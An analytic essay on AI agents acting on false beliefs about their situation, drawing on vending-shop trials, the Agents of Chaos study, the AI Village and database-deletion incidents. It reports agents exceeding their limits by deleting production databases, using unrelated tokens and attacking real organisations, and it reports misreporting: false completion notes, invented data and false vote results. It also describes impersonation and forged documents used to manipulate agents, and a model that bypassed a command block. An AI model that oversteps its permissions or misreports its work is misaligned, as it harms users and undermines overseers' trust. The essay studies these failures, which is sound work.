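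Seymour Cash, which was chief executive in this trial too, stopped the free promotion. Long responded with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour Cash's powers and halted all for-profit sales. Wilkins reports that Seymour Cash resisted somewhat before giving in, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that both agents accepted the documents without question. Everything became free again. By Wilkins's account, the trial ended with the shop about $1,000 in debt, which would be a loss of about $2,000 counting the money it started with. The Decoder says only that the losses exceeded $1,000.

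The invented policy and the forged documents gave the agents false beliefs about the rules of the business and who could change them. A new employee might not have known the newspaper's policy on vending machines either, but they would have known that a company's board doesn't usually make decisions about snacks, or send its decisions through a reporter who has already got the shop to give away its stock. They would also have asked a manager before acting on the documents.

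The two-hour giveaway didn't require the agent to believe anything false about anyone. Its instructions were to generate profits, but it was argued into a bad decision and announced that every item would be free. The PlayStation purchase is harder to classify. The agent had earlier refused to buy one, so it must have had some grasp of why the purchase was a bad idea, but The Decoder reports that it later justified the order as marketing.

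The Decoder suggests that very long chat histories may have overloaded the agent's context window, leaving it unable to follow its own rules. That would fit the timing, because the agent kept to them when few people were writing to it. But as more journalists joined, more people were also trying to persuade it, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, and the agent needed permission to spend more than $80, so a person probably approved the order. If so, the kind of human check that had stopped the $5 MacBooks did not stop this purchase, perhaps because the newsroom wanted to see what would happen.

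### Owners and strangers

A shopkeeper has to listen to its customers, even if it shouldn't always obey them, but a personal assistant has to know whose orders to take. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) examined this with six agents over two weeks in February 2026. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had email, lasting memory, the ability to run commands and an account on the chat service Discord. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

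An agent's owner was the person who set it up and could change its permissions, and anyone else who dealt with it was a non-owner. Twenty AI researchers took part and were encouraged to find ways to make the agents fail. The agents carried out most of the non-owners' requests, including ones that did nothing for the owner, and refused mainly those that looked suspicious. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person.

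In one test, a researcher posed as an agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation in a conversation where the researcher had already aroused its suspicion. In a new conversation, with no record of the earlier one, it accepted the same researcher as its owner and followed instructions to delete its memory files and transfer administrative access. A human assistant would have remembered the first attempt and stayed on guard. The agent's main error was believing that the researcher was its owner, since an owner is entitled to give such orders.

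In another case, the agent's error was closer to simply giving in. It had published the names of several researchers without their consent, and one of them objected. The agent offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected this and each later offer as inadequate, until the agent agreed to leave the server. It correctly recognised that it had done something wrong, and it had not mistaken the researcher for its owner. When its owner told it that it could stay, it immediately agreed. A new employee would have apologised, taken down the name and told their boss about the complaint.

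The agents also turned some impostors away. Two agents received an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the email, but they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account. A thief in control of that account would have given the same answer. A human assistant could have phoned the owner or checked in person.

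The same two agents showed how one agent might learn from another's experience with a person. A researcher asked each to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When they discussed the requests, the agent that had refused warned that the researcher was probing both of them, and the other promised to stop complying. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the promise in the second agent's memory files, so it might not have remembered the warning the next time.

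Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom the agent serves, whom it deals with, who else its actions might affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, they argue, agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. They think part of the problem is fundamental, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, and nothing in the text proves who wrote it.

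This is a strong point about the model, but an agent also has a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. The scaffold can check which account sent a message before the model reads it, and can block certain tools unless the request comes from the owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest that giving an agent its owner's permanent Discord ID would partly solve the problem on Discord. They expect the problem to be much harder to solve for agents that work across many services, some of which have no reliable way to identify people.

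Their study shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. They also built the agents with software called OpenClaw but did not follow its security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The results may therefore exaggerate the risk for a private assistant that receives messages only from its owner. They are more relevant to an agent that runs a shop, which can't avoid messages from strangers.

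### The Fortune trial

A later trial went better. Before a Fortune conference in Arizona in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent tasked with obtaining items for attendees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that they immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to order edible insects, firearms or marijuana, although marijuana is legal in Arizona. One editor then used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff and instructing Vendo to treat the request as officially approved. Vendo rejected that too.

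A new employee could have phoned the hotel or asked one of the people named in the letter. It isn't clear that Vendo recognised the letter as a forgery. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said he was relieved, because it would be worrying if people could get illegal goods from AIs so easily. His remark suggests that the letter accompanied a request Vendo would have refused from anyone. At the Journal, people used forged board documents to request only free snacks, which are harmless enough to raise no alarm.

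Shapira and colleagues observed something similar when their agents refused requests that looked dangerous and granted most others. Agents may be judging the request more than the person making it. If so, Vendo's refusal is weak evidence that newer agents are better at recognising impostors, and a forged letter asking for something ordinary would have been a better test.

Vendo made its worst mistake when dozens of requests arrived at once. It lost track of several orders and noted that it had obtained items when it had not. This is an example of false success, in which an agent reports that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. Vendo ended up ordering everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

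No one seems to have pressed Vendo to write those notes, so the error looks like a false belief about its own work rather than a concession to a customer. Petersson said the agent is very good with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" when people ask for a hundred things at once. A new employee with 25 people making demands might also forget to place an order, but would be less likely to write down that they had placed it. A colleague who relied on Vendo's notes would have thought the missing items were already taken care of.

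## False beliefs about their own bodies, powers and past actions

Vendo recorded that it had obtained items when it had not, which was a mistake about its own actions. Other agents have been wrong about whether they have a body, whether they own a phone and what they did yesterday, all things a human worker knows without checking. An agent has to work these out from its context, where it also gets its information about customers and stock. If the context leaves something out, the model may assume whatever would be true of a person.

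### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

In the first phase of Project Vend, an AI agent ran Anthropic's office shop. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent became irritated and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Doing so would have hurt the shop, which depended on Andon Labs for its stock.

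During the overnight exchange, the agent claimed it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. Anthropic writes that the agent then seemed to suddenly start acting as a real human.

The next morning, the agent told customers it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. The agent became alarmed about its identity and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

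The agent eventually noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting with security, where it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. The agent gave this explanation to the baffled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop. It had corrected its belief about itself through a confabulation, and on most other dates it would not have had such a convenient explanation.

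Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It mentions that the agent had discovered some of the deceptive parts of the set-up, such as the use of Slack instead of email, but does not claim that this caused the episode. It concludes only that models can behave unpredictably when working with very long contexts. It adds that several agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

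The agent's training data probably explains the mistake, though this is conjecture. People wrote most of the text that a language model learns from, and in that text, anyone who runs a shop and negotiates with suppliers has a body. They have met their suppliers, they sign contracts in offices and they may well own a blazer. The agent's context read like such a person's correspondence, so a mention of a face-to-face meeting was a plausible continuation. A human with a false memory of signing a contract would also remember being somewhere else that day. The agent had only its notes and messages, and if those didn't record how the contract began, nothing in them contradicted the claim about Evergreen Terrace.

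The explanation also accounts for how the story grew. Once the agent had written that it visited an address, that message became part of the context it was continuing, and a delivery in person was a natural next step. The explanation accounts less well for what happened after the employees objected, because by then the contradiction was in the context too. Even before that, the agent had a tool for requesting physical labour, which was a hint that it could not do such work itself. The explanation also does not account for why the confusion began on this particular night.

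### The AI Village

Quite different models made similar mistakes in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account for mail and documents, and a group chat shared with the other agents, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* Every one to four weeks, the organisers set an open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity or building an audience for a newsletter. Between April and December 2025, they ran 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies on 16 goals. Tekofsky calls the results existence proofs. They show that a behaviour can happen, but not how often it would happen with another copy of the same model.

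The best-known cases involve o3, an OpenAI model. One of the agents' first goals was to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. The agents had no money, but AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 invented a budget and started looking for a venue in the San Francisco Bay Area. Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with one venue by email before finding out that it cost $7,500.

Later the agents wanted to phone the Oakland library, which had not answered their emails, but none of them could speak or hear. Claude Opus 4 realised that it couldn't make the call. Claude Sonnet 3.7 emailed the organisers to ask a human to make it. o3 insisted that it had a phone and that the team could rely on it to call venues. All three agents had much the same equipment, and the other two worked out that they couldn't make calls with it, so o3's error can't have come only from a lack of information.

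Over 26 days, o3 sent only one email to a venue. The organisers eventually told the agents to choose a park, and 23 people came to the event in San Francisco's Dolores Park. AI Digest suspects the venue search would have gone much better with one of the Claude models in charge.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* proposes that o3's inventions start as placeholders that it later mistakes for facts. When o3 had to create a Twitter account with an empty memory and got stuck, it made up a name and password as placeholders. The scaffold compresses an agent's memory over time, and the compressed version may keep the name but lose the warning that it is invented. The organisers compared the models and found that only o3 often made up data and then forgot it was fake. A phone or a budget could have started as a placeholder too, although the organisers do not trace either to a specific one.

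They also noticed that o3's inventions tended to put it in charge, which fits forgetfulness less well. For example, a team that believes one member has the only phone has to go through that member. When people in the chat asked for the result of a vote on whether o3 should keep leading the event, o3 reported, without checking, that it had won. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3.

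The organisers had not caught o3 stating an intention to lie. Tekofsky reports that they later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. Those fabrications were deliberate, so they were not false beliefs. For most of the Village's other false statements, the reasoning contains no sign of intent either way, so false belief is the most natural interpretation but not an established one.

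Some agents in early 2025 also mistook themselves for humans, as the shopkeeper had, and planned events and experiments that they would attend in person. People who plan a party normally expect to be there, so the role may again have led the agents to assume they had bodies. For a while, o3 also went by a human name, Olivia Zhao.

Tekofsky writes that during an online chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that joined the AI Village late in 2025, seemed to believe that a human operated its computer and that this person was getting slow and needed coffee. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, a summary written by an AI, reports that the agent explained, "The machine is fine; the operator was clumsy." Many of the agents were blaming the chess website for their own misplaced clicks. If Tekofsky is right, Gemini 3 Pro correctly noticed that the website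 was not at fault, but then blamed a nonexistent person for its own mistakes. However, the AI-written summary calls the operator the agent's "human helper", and Village agents could ask human volunteers for help with some tasks, so the belief may have been less strange than it sounds.

An agent can also believe that it has fewer powers than it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help, when it was only misclicking. A missed button and a broken one look much the same to the agent, because in both cases the next screenshot shows no change. The agent recorded its failed clicks as software faults, and Tekofsky thinks these notes led it to expect the next failed click to be a fault too.

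### Tea and the lease

Luna, the San Francisco store's agent, gave false accounts of its own past actions. When an NBC News reporter phoned before the store's grand opening in April 2026, Luna said it had ordered tea from a particular vendor and explained why the tea suited the store's brand, but the store did not sell tea. Luna also told NBC News in writing that it had signed the lease, although the law required a person to sign it.

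These errors probably had different causes. PYMNTS reports that Luna's voice ran on Gemini Flash-Lite, a faster and cheaper model that is more prone to confusion, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled its writing. A model on a phone call has to answer at once and may not have had the stock list in its context. According to Claw Times, which relays NBC's reporting, Luna corrected the claim by email within minutes, so the right answer was within reach. (Tea may have arrived later, since Luna listed it among the store's products in an interview with Sherwood News.)

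The claim about the lease came from the stronger model and more closely resembles the one about the contract at Evergreen Terrace. Luna had arranged nearly everything else at the store, and a human manager who had done all that might well have signed the lease too. An Andon Labs co-founder laughed and said that Luna had lied about the lease, but the lie would have been pointless, because the company's founders had signed the lease themselves and could contradict it immediately. Claw Times also reports that Luna offered to "come by the studio" of an art vendor.

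In its email about the tea, Luna said it tended to make up plausible details "under conversational pressure". This describes the behaviour well but is weak evidence about the cause. The model that wrote the email was not the one that had spoken on the phone, and models can invent explanations as easily as they invent orders. For example, the shopkeeper's account of its April Fool's modification was neat but false.

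An agent can also be wrong about how much money it has. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told NBC News that the company's earlier vending agents did not understand how close they were to bankruptcy and kept buying, while Luna had a better grasp of how much money it had.

These facts bear on the optimist claim differently from the demand for candles or the identity of a stranger on Slack, because whoever builds the scaffold already knows whether the agent has a phone, a budget or a body, and can tell it so in a few sentences. If agents lack such facts only because nobody has stated them, their ignorance would be easy to fix and would give step 2 little support.

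### Promises that nothing can carry out

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when somebody does write those sentences. They studied a common error in which a user asks a chatbot for a reminder and it promises one for tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. They call this an empty commitment, meaning a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or scaffold can carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the agent is set up at that moment, so the researchers could judge a single reply without waiting to see whether the reminder came.

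The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for things that outlast a conversation, such as setting a reminder, reporting when a job finishes, arranging a callback or remembering an allergy for next time. They gave these to four fairly small models with downloadable weights. The first version of the test had no tools. The second added tools with no lasting effect, such as a clock and a calculator. Three more each added one means of acting later: a scheduler, a memory that survives between conversations, or a way to pass the request to human staff. The researchers ran every version twice, once without telling the model anything about what it could do after its reply, and once with a short paragraph of facts beginning "You run only when the user sends a message."

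When the models had no tools and no such paragraph, 45.9 per cent of replies failed. In 37.2 per cent of replies, the model made an empty promise, and in 8.7 per cent it claimed to have done something it had not done, such as setting the reminder. The best of the four models failed in about 35 per cent of replies and the worst in about 60 per cent. Most of the successful replies told the user plainly that the model couldn't do what they asked, so the models could recognise the limit, but not reliably.

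An AI model labelled the replies behind the headline figure, and people who checked a sample found that it sometimes marked an acceptable reply as a failure. The rate is still at least 31.5 per cent if every such disagreement is resolved in the tested models' favour. The researchers wrote roughly half the requests themselves, mostly of the kinds that draw the most promises. The models failed on 26.2 per cent of requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands and 12.0 per cent of those from customer-support data. The error must be much rarer in everyday use, because most messages to a chatbot don't ask for anything to happen later.

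Adding the paragraph of facts cut the failure rate without tools from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent. This is good evidence that missing situational knowledge caused a large share of the failures, because the paragraph was the only difference between the two versions. But missing information cannot explain the quarter of replies that still failed with the facts in the context.

When the model had a scheduler, the failure rate started lower, at 14.8 per cent, and the paragraph made no difference to it. An agent that knows it has a tool can still fail to use it. Some models promised a reminder but never called the tool to set it, and with the memory tool, about one reply in ten claimed to have saved something that the model had not saved. A stricter instruction to use the right tool or decline removed most of the failures when the models had no tools. With a scheduler, it helped less and made the models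 refuse more reminders that they could have set.

One comparison in the study bears on the conjecture about roles. The researchers gave each model either a general role as a helpful assistant or a job in customer support at an electricity and gas company. Without tools, the support agents failed less often overall, but 27.3 per cent of their promises committed a colleague or a team to do something, against 1.3 per cent for the general assistant. The models had no way to reach any such colleagues. The job description alone changed which powers the model assumed it had. A shopkeeper's job might similarly lead a model to invent a supplier called Sarah, but the comparison doesn't show that a role can make a model believe it is wearing a blazer.

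The researchers also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. Without tools or the paragraph, it failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies. Across all the versions, it gave 5,860 replies and never claimed an action it had not taken. The same model also labelled the replies, which could have favoured it, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation. Strong models seem to have mostly stopped making this error in short exchanges. The shopkeeper and o3 went wrong after days or weeks of accumulated messages and notes, which a test with one request at a time does not reproduce.

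### Mistaking the real world for a test

As agents stopped mistaking themselves for people, some began to doubt, wrongly, that the people and systems around them were real. They had some reason for doubt, since companies train and test models in simulated settings. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the Village's agents more often assumed they were being trained or evaluated. Gemini 3 Pro referred in its reasoning to 31 December 2025 "in this simulation", although its emails went to real people.

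Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular viewers of the Village, suggest in their informal account *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that the date itself was part of the problem. Gemini 3 models tended to doubt that time had passed since their training data ended, so a correct date looked to them like part of a staged scene. The two viewers also suspect that a second model was rewriting the reasoning before viewers saw it, which may have caused some of the confusion.

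The error does more damage when the agent's task would be harmful outside a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The instructions said that this was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the real internet, and three of them gained access to the systems of real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it wasn't the real internet, partly because the systems showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged.

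In that first account, from July, Anthropic called the models' belief arguably reasonable and mainly blamed the set-up. On this view, the incidents were simple situational blunders: a false instruction led to a false belief, which led to a harmful act. By September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic instead thought that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing the task.

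One of its experiments compared Claude Mythos 5 during the incident with fresh copies of the same model. The copies saw each result from the incident on its own and had to say whether it came from a real system. They judged 79 per cent to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. Part of this gap is understandable, because the copies were answering a direct question and had not read an instruction that everything was simulated.

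In a second experiment, the researchers returned the model to a point just before it committed to its most harmful plan and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, yet it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when told explicitly that it had reached the public internet. If the false belief had been causing the action, weakening it should have changed the model's behaviour more.

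Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake about permission therefore seems to have affected its actions more than Mythos 5's mistake about what was real affected that model's, and it better fits the definition of a situational blunder.

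Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with its July 2026 security tests, in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, sometimes against real people and organisations. In its report, quoted by Willison, the institute wrote that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

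## Unseen dangers in software systems

In Anthropic's security exercises, agents mistook real companies' computers for part of a simulation. Agents that write and maintain software make a more ordinary version of this mistake when they take a live system for a spare copy. Most companies run several copies of their software. Customers use the production copy, and programmers try out changes on copies with names like development, test and staging. A programmer can usually empty a staging database without harming anybody, but the same command in production can stop the business.

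A coding agent learns about a system mostly by reading its files, which leave out much of what makes a command dangerous. For example, a program typically finds its database through an address stored in a setting. The address may be a meaningless string of letters and numbers, and the code that uses it looks the same whether the database holds test records or real customers' orders.

An agent may also not know how backups are stored or what a password permits. A hosting company may keep backups on the same disk as the data, or delete them automatically when somebody deletes the data, and nothing in the agent's working folder would show this. Programs identify themselves to each other with tokens, which are long passwords that rarely indicate what they permit. A token created for a minor chore may also allow its holder to delete everything in the account. The people who built the system may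 know these things, but they may also have forgotten them or never found out.

### Replit and the SaaStr database

Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people starting software businesses, was using it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. According to the Fast Company article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit also hosted the database, and Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

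It is hard to establish what the agent believed. It told Lemkin afterwards that it had "panicked" and, according to SFist (2025), called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Like Luna's account of its mistake about the tea, these later explanations are weak evidence of the cause. Wang and colleagues suggest a more concrete one, that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. On this account, the agent acted as though it were working on a development copy, but the only copy was the one in use.

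Wang and colleagues tested the idea by rebuilding the situation offline. An agent had to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the tests for its work ran on the production database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the runs. In a matched control, which differed only in that the tests used a temporary database, all 15 runs left the records intact. The experiment shows that a shared database is enough to produce this kind of loss, though it can't establish what Replit's agent was doing in 2025.

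The agent's action in the original case is harder to excuse because there was a code freeze, and Lemkin had told the agent many times to ask before changing anything. A false belief about the database could explain why a change seemed harmless, but not why the agent made one without asking. In the rebuilt version, the harmful step was running tests, which many programmers would not count as a change.

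According to SFist, the agent then invented reports and user data and said that recovery was impossible. SFist calls this an attempted cover-up. The invented reports might fit that description, but the claim about recovery does not, because an agent trying to hide the damage would have no reason to exaggerate it. The agent more likely did not know what its platform could do. Replit's introductory documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverses database changes.

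Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. He later tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion reported in headlines such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), but the loss was temporary. It might have become permanent if Lemkin had trusted the agent and not tried the rollback.

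### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes what happened there on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, a programming tool, was doing a routine task in the company's staging copy. It ran into credentials that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, and writes that he had no idea it could delete data.

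The volume the agent deleted held the production database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether other copies of the software used the same volume. This explanation also came after the fact, but it fits the task, and nothing suggests the agent wanted to destroy production data.

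Even a correct guess would not have justified the deletion, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane says the agent broke explicit safety rules. But the rule it quoted to him prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requested them. The deletion did not go through git, so it violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording.

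Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these firms, which were his customers, reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

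Crane published his account before anyone knew whether the data had survived, and Railway's version corrects it in several respects. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it recovered all of the data. The single command therefore cut off the customer's access to both the database and its backups, but it did not permanently erase the data.

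Crane also wrote that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it full access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation made a different error, writing that the agent had deleted the company's production code. The agent deleted data, and in Crane's account nobody knowingly gave it access to production.

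The agent also seems not to have taken into account that Railway's programming interface, where it sent its command, deleted volumes immediately. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He describes what followed in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

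The agent was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the servers, databases and other resources it manages. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left this file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing course platform and began building it again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. The agent was already creating them, because he had turned off its requests for permission.

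Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him a list first. While the agent removed duplicates one at a time, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer and told the agent where to find it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new state file with the old one. It then suggested a quicker method, `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead.

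The state file now listed the live course platform, but Grigorev and the agent both acted as though it listed only the duplicates. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores, including 1,943,200 rows in a single table. AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

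Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a set-up mistake on the new laptop that left the software without an accurate record of what was real. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion. The same command would have removed only duplicates if the agent had run it before unpacking the archive. It became dangerous when the agent loaded the correct state file. Because this agent had unpacked the file itself, it had better access to the missing fact than the agent at PocketOS did.

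Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### The home directory

On 10 July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer was using GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship model OpenAI had released the day before, for a clean-up task on his Mac. The model ran in a highly autonomous mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), a second agent that was reviewing the work wrongly expanded the variable `$HOME` and ran a command that began deleting Shumer's entire home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. By the time Shumer stopped the command, it had deleted most of his files.

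`$HOME` is an environment variable, a name that stands for a value on a particular computer. The computer replaces it with the location of the user's home directory before running a command that contains it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, investigated several such reports and found that, most commonly, the model had tried to make `$HOME` refer to a temporary folder, then made "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home directory (quoted in Willison, 2026). It acted as though `$HOME` still referred to the temporary folder.

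Sottiaux's statement doesn't explain how the new value was lost. The change may have applied to only one command, after which the variable returned to its usual value. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says that the model cleared the environment variable, but clearing a variable doesn't delete any files.

The command Shumer's agent used does not move files to the Trash, so recovering them generally requires a separate backup. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Shumer said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, got in touch to offer help. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before carrying it out.

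This is the least clear example of a situational blunder among the four. The value of `$HOME` is a fact about one computer at one moment, but losing track of a value one has just changed is also an ordinary programming slip. An earlier case, in which Claude Code deleted most of the files on another user's Mac, was more plainly a slip. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis that a list of three folders to delete had a stray `~/` at the end, which is shorthand for the home directory.

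### Is the agent or the system to blame?

In each case, people had helped create the danger. Replit's agent could reach the live database during development, and a file at PocketOS contained a powerful token. Grigorev had combined two projects and turned off permission requests, and Shumer acknowledged giving the agent full access to his computer. Grigorev and Shumer chose to take some risk, but Crane says he didn't know what the PocketOS token could do.

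Many engineers conclude that system design is mainly at fault. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, argues that every reported deletion by GPT-5.6 happened when the agent had full access and no sandbox, a barrier that limits which files and systems an agent can touch. Sottiaux said only that this was the most common situation. It is impossible to tell from the reports how often sandboxed agents attempt such deletions, because nobody loses files when the sandbox blocks the attempt. But that protection is a reason to use sandboxes, which work whether or not the agent understands what it is about to do.

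Grigorev, who wrote that the incident was his fault, thinks that blocking particular commands is not enough. He told Rootly about a post in which Codex, blocked from using the standard deletion command, wrote a short program that deleted the files anyway. He concludes that an agent should have no access to production, though he accepts some risk on his own small project. He now runs Terraform commands himself. Crane blames Cursor and Railway rather than himself, but he wants a similar remedy. He argues that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the limits have to be built into the tokens and the API. A commenter in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, was less sympathetic and suggested that customers would be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file.

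The argument for blaming the agents begins with the fact that human engineers often have the same access. Abdelwahab writes that a person knows production and staging are different even when the programming interface treats them alike, and that a person who makes a mistake tends to stop and ask for help. An agent may misunderstand the system and keep going. Railway had a reason to draw attention to the agent, since its own interface was the other possible cause, but it also changed the interface, which Tom's Hardware interpreted as accepting some of the blame.

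OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the day before Shumer lost his files, provides stronger evidence against the agents. OpenAI restarted GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, from the same points in earlier coding sessions. Both models rarely took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often. System design can't explain the difference because both models worked in the same environments.

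In one example from OpenAI's internal use, a user allowed the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When the model couldn't find them where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It had no false belief about which machines the user had named. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux declined to put all the blame on users, saying the model should not behave this way even with full access.

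Both sides are partly right, because these losses required both an agent that would act on a guess and a system that let the guess do damage. The harm disappeared when Wang and colleagues changed the system, and the rate of harmful actions changed when OpenAI changed the model. The argument about system design is more useful to somebody who wants to protect a database right away, since a barrier works with any model, but it is weaker evidence about what agents know. A sandbox makes an agent's ignorance harmless without reducing it, so it also removes the visible failures that the optimist claim depends on.

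The customer usually bears most of the cost, whoever is at fault. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund, but only out of goodwill. The 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limit each company's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. That amount would rarely cover the loss of a customer's main database.

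### The checks nobody made

The agents were doing ordinary work, and no attacker was involved, as in most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues studied. In each case, a check that took a few minutes at most would have revealed the danger. Replit's agent could have compared its database's address with the live site's, and the PocketOS agent could have looked up what was using the volume. Terraform can list everything it is about to destroy, and one short command prints the value of `$HOME`.

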